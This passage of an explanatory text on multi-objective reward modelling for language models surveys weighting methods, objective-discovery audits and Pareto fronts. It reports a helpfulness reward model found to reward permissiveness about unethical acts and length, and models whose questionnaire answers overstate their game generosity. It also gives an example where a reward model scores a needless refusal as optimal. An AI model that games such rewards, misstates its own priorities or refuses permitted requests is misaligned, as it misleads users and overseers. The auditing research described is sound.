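Another alternative to weights is to maximize one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, as Agnihotri (2025) does in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*. This resembles the delivery manager's rule of maximizing speed while keeping safety above a minimum level. A threshold may be easier to explain than a weight, but a threshold on a learned score still depends on that score's units.

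### Weights learned from judgements

Developers can also fit the weights to people's comparisons. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a gating network, a small network that reads the prompt and outputs the weights. One part of the reward model scores a response on attributes such as correctness and verbosity. For prompt x and response y, the total is

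$$R(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y),$$

where the $r_k$ are the attribute scores and the $g_k$ are non-negative weights that sum to one. With the attribute scores fixed, the gating network learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose one response scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.3 for warmth, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. The first has the higher weighted total only if correctness has more than 0.625 of the weight. Suppose also that pairs of responses to a tax question and to a message about a bereavement both have these scores, and people prefer the more correct response to the first and the warmer response to the second. No single pair of weights fits both choices, but a gating network can fit them because it sets the weights separately for each prompt.

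This is the problem of learning weights for known rewards, except that the weights are a function of the prompt. Each comparison constrains the weights for one prompt, and the network has to generalize to others. The fitted weights still depend on the units of the attribute scores, so they don't by themselves measure how much people care about each attribute.

For rubrics, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, derive the weights by asking a language model which of two criteria matters more for the prompt. Asking for all the weights at once helped little in their tests. They ask about each pair in both orders and accept the result only if the two answers agree. They then treat the more important criterion as α times as important as the other, or the two as equal if neither wins.

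These ratios form a matrix A, and the weights are its principal eigenvector, the solution of

$$A\mathbf{w}=\lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}$$

with the largest possible λ, scaled to sum to one. When the ratios are consistent, the weights reproduce them exactly. When they are not, as when a model ranks one criterion above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first, λ exceeds the number of criteria. If the excess is too large, the method asks again, showing the model its earlier answers and reasons.

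In one of their examples, the prompt asks for the capital of France. One response names Paris, and the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With three equally weighted criteria, the wrong answer scores two thirds and the right answer one third. If correctness is more important than the other two criteria and α is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If α is 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two responses tie. The judgements determine only which criterion matters more, and the researchers chose α separately for each benchmark.

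On six benchmarks, the method's accuracy at picking the preferred response in each pair was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with equal weights. The largest gain was from 72.0% to 76.2%. Weights that a model generated directly changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with the learned weights raised its length-adjusted win rate on a standard test from 16.7% to 23.5%, while training with equal weights raised it to 19.1%.

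These results show that the weights help predict overall preferences, but not that people would agree with the individual judgements about importance, which all came from a language model. Yang and colleagues warn that in a specialized field such as healthcare, the model may lack the knowledge needed for these judgements.

### Inferring objectives from a trained model

An auditor may want to know which objectives a model has learned, whatever its developer intended. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) try to describe a reward signal as a short weighted list of objectives in plain English. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses copies of the model saved at several points in training. It works as follows:

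1. Find prompts where the current list predicts the reward badly.
2. Show a language model how the responses to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to propose objectives that could explain the changes.
3. Choose the proposal that most improves the prediction.
4. Keep it if several judge models agree on how to score it and its average score follows a regular trend during training.

The steps repeat until the list reaches a chosen length. In one list for a reward model meant to measure helpfulness, the coefficients were 0.35 for specific and clear advice, 0.27 for longer responses and 0.08 for being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts.

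To test the lists, the researchers trained new models on them, which earned more than 90% of the original model's reward. But different lists can predict the same reward equally well, for the same reason that comparisons don't determine the robot's objectives. When the researchers ran Obj-Disco 34 times on the helpfulness reward, it found a harmful objective in 58.8% of the runs. The best competing method without a hand-written list found one in 20.6%. An auditor who ran Obj-Disco once would still have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem.

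Human participants saw responses from four models and picked the one most like the original. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The method also requires the reward signal and saved copies of the model, so someone with access only to the finished chatbot can't use it.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, work from behaviour alone. They gave three language models written priorities and had them play three games about shared resources with a scripted partner. If X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the effect on the environment, the assumed utility is proportional to

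$$\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E.$$

The researchers estimated these weights from the models' choices, together with parameters for short-sighted planning, repetition and random mistakes. The correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game, so the models broadly followed their instructions.

The models were less accurate at finer trade-offs. Instructed weights of 0.33 and 0.50 on earnings led to nearly the same average inferred weights, 0.47 and 0.48. Models told to care only about the environment had an average inferred weight on it of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The inferred weights also predicted new choices better than the instructed weights did, so the differences between them weren't just estimation error.

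Without instructions about priorities, the models' answers to standard questionnaires implied roughly equal weight on their own and the partner's earnings, but in the games they put almost no weight on the partner's earnings. An auditor who relied on the questionnaires would have expected much more generous behaviour.

Abels and colleagues caution that their method can't fully separate a model's preferences from its mistakes. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to its partner's interests, or it may fail to predict the later benefits. Even so, weights inferred in one game generally predicted choices in another at least as well as the assumption that the model followed its instructions perfectly.

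### A Pareto front over learned scores

In this work, a Pareto front is a plot of the combinations of average scores, usually from reward models, that a particular training procedure achieved. Rame and colleagues point out that the true front is unknown, because better data or a better algorithm could improve every score. They therefore compare merging with separate training while keeping everything else the same.

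The Pareto front also depends on which answers get high scores. Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it added advice to check local laws and obtain a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Suppose a reward model gives the refusal the highest harmlessness score, but people consider the answer about licences just as harmless and more useful. The refusal would then be Pareto-optimal under the model's scores, even though people's judgments imply that the answer about licences dominates it.

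Conversely, if both reward models favour long responses, a short answer may look dominated even though many people would prefer it. Scores based on pooled comparisons can also hide disagreement about what counts as helpful.

Using different reward models for training and testing catches some of these errors. When Lee and colleagues rescored responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead. The rival method Rewards-in-Context, which learns from prompts containing target scores, fell far behind, apparently because it had learned the quirks of its own reward models. But this check misses any error that the training and test reward models share.

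In a more direct test, people would state their priorities and then choose between a response produced under their own weights and one produced under someone else's, without knowing which was which. Hwang and colleagues used a similar test to measure win rates for their household robot.
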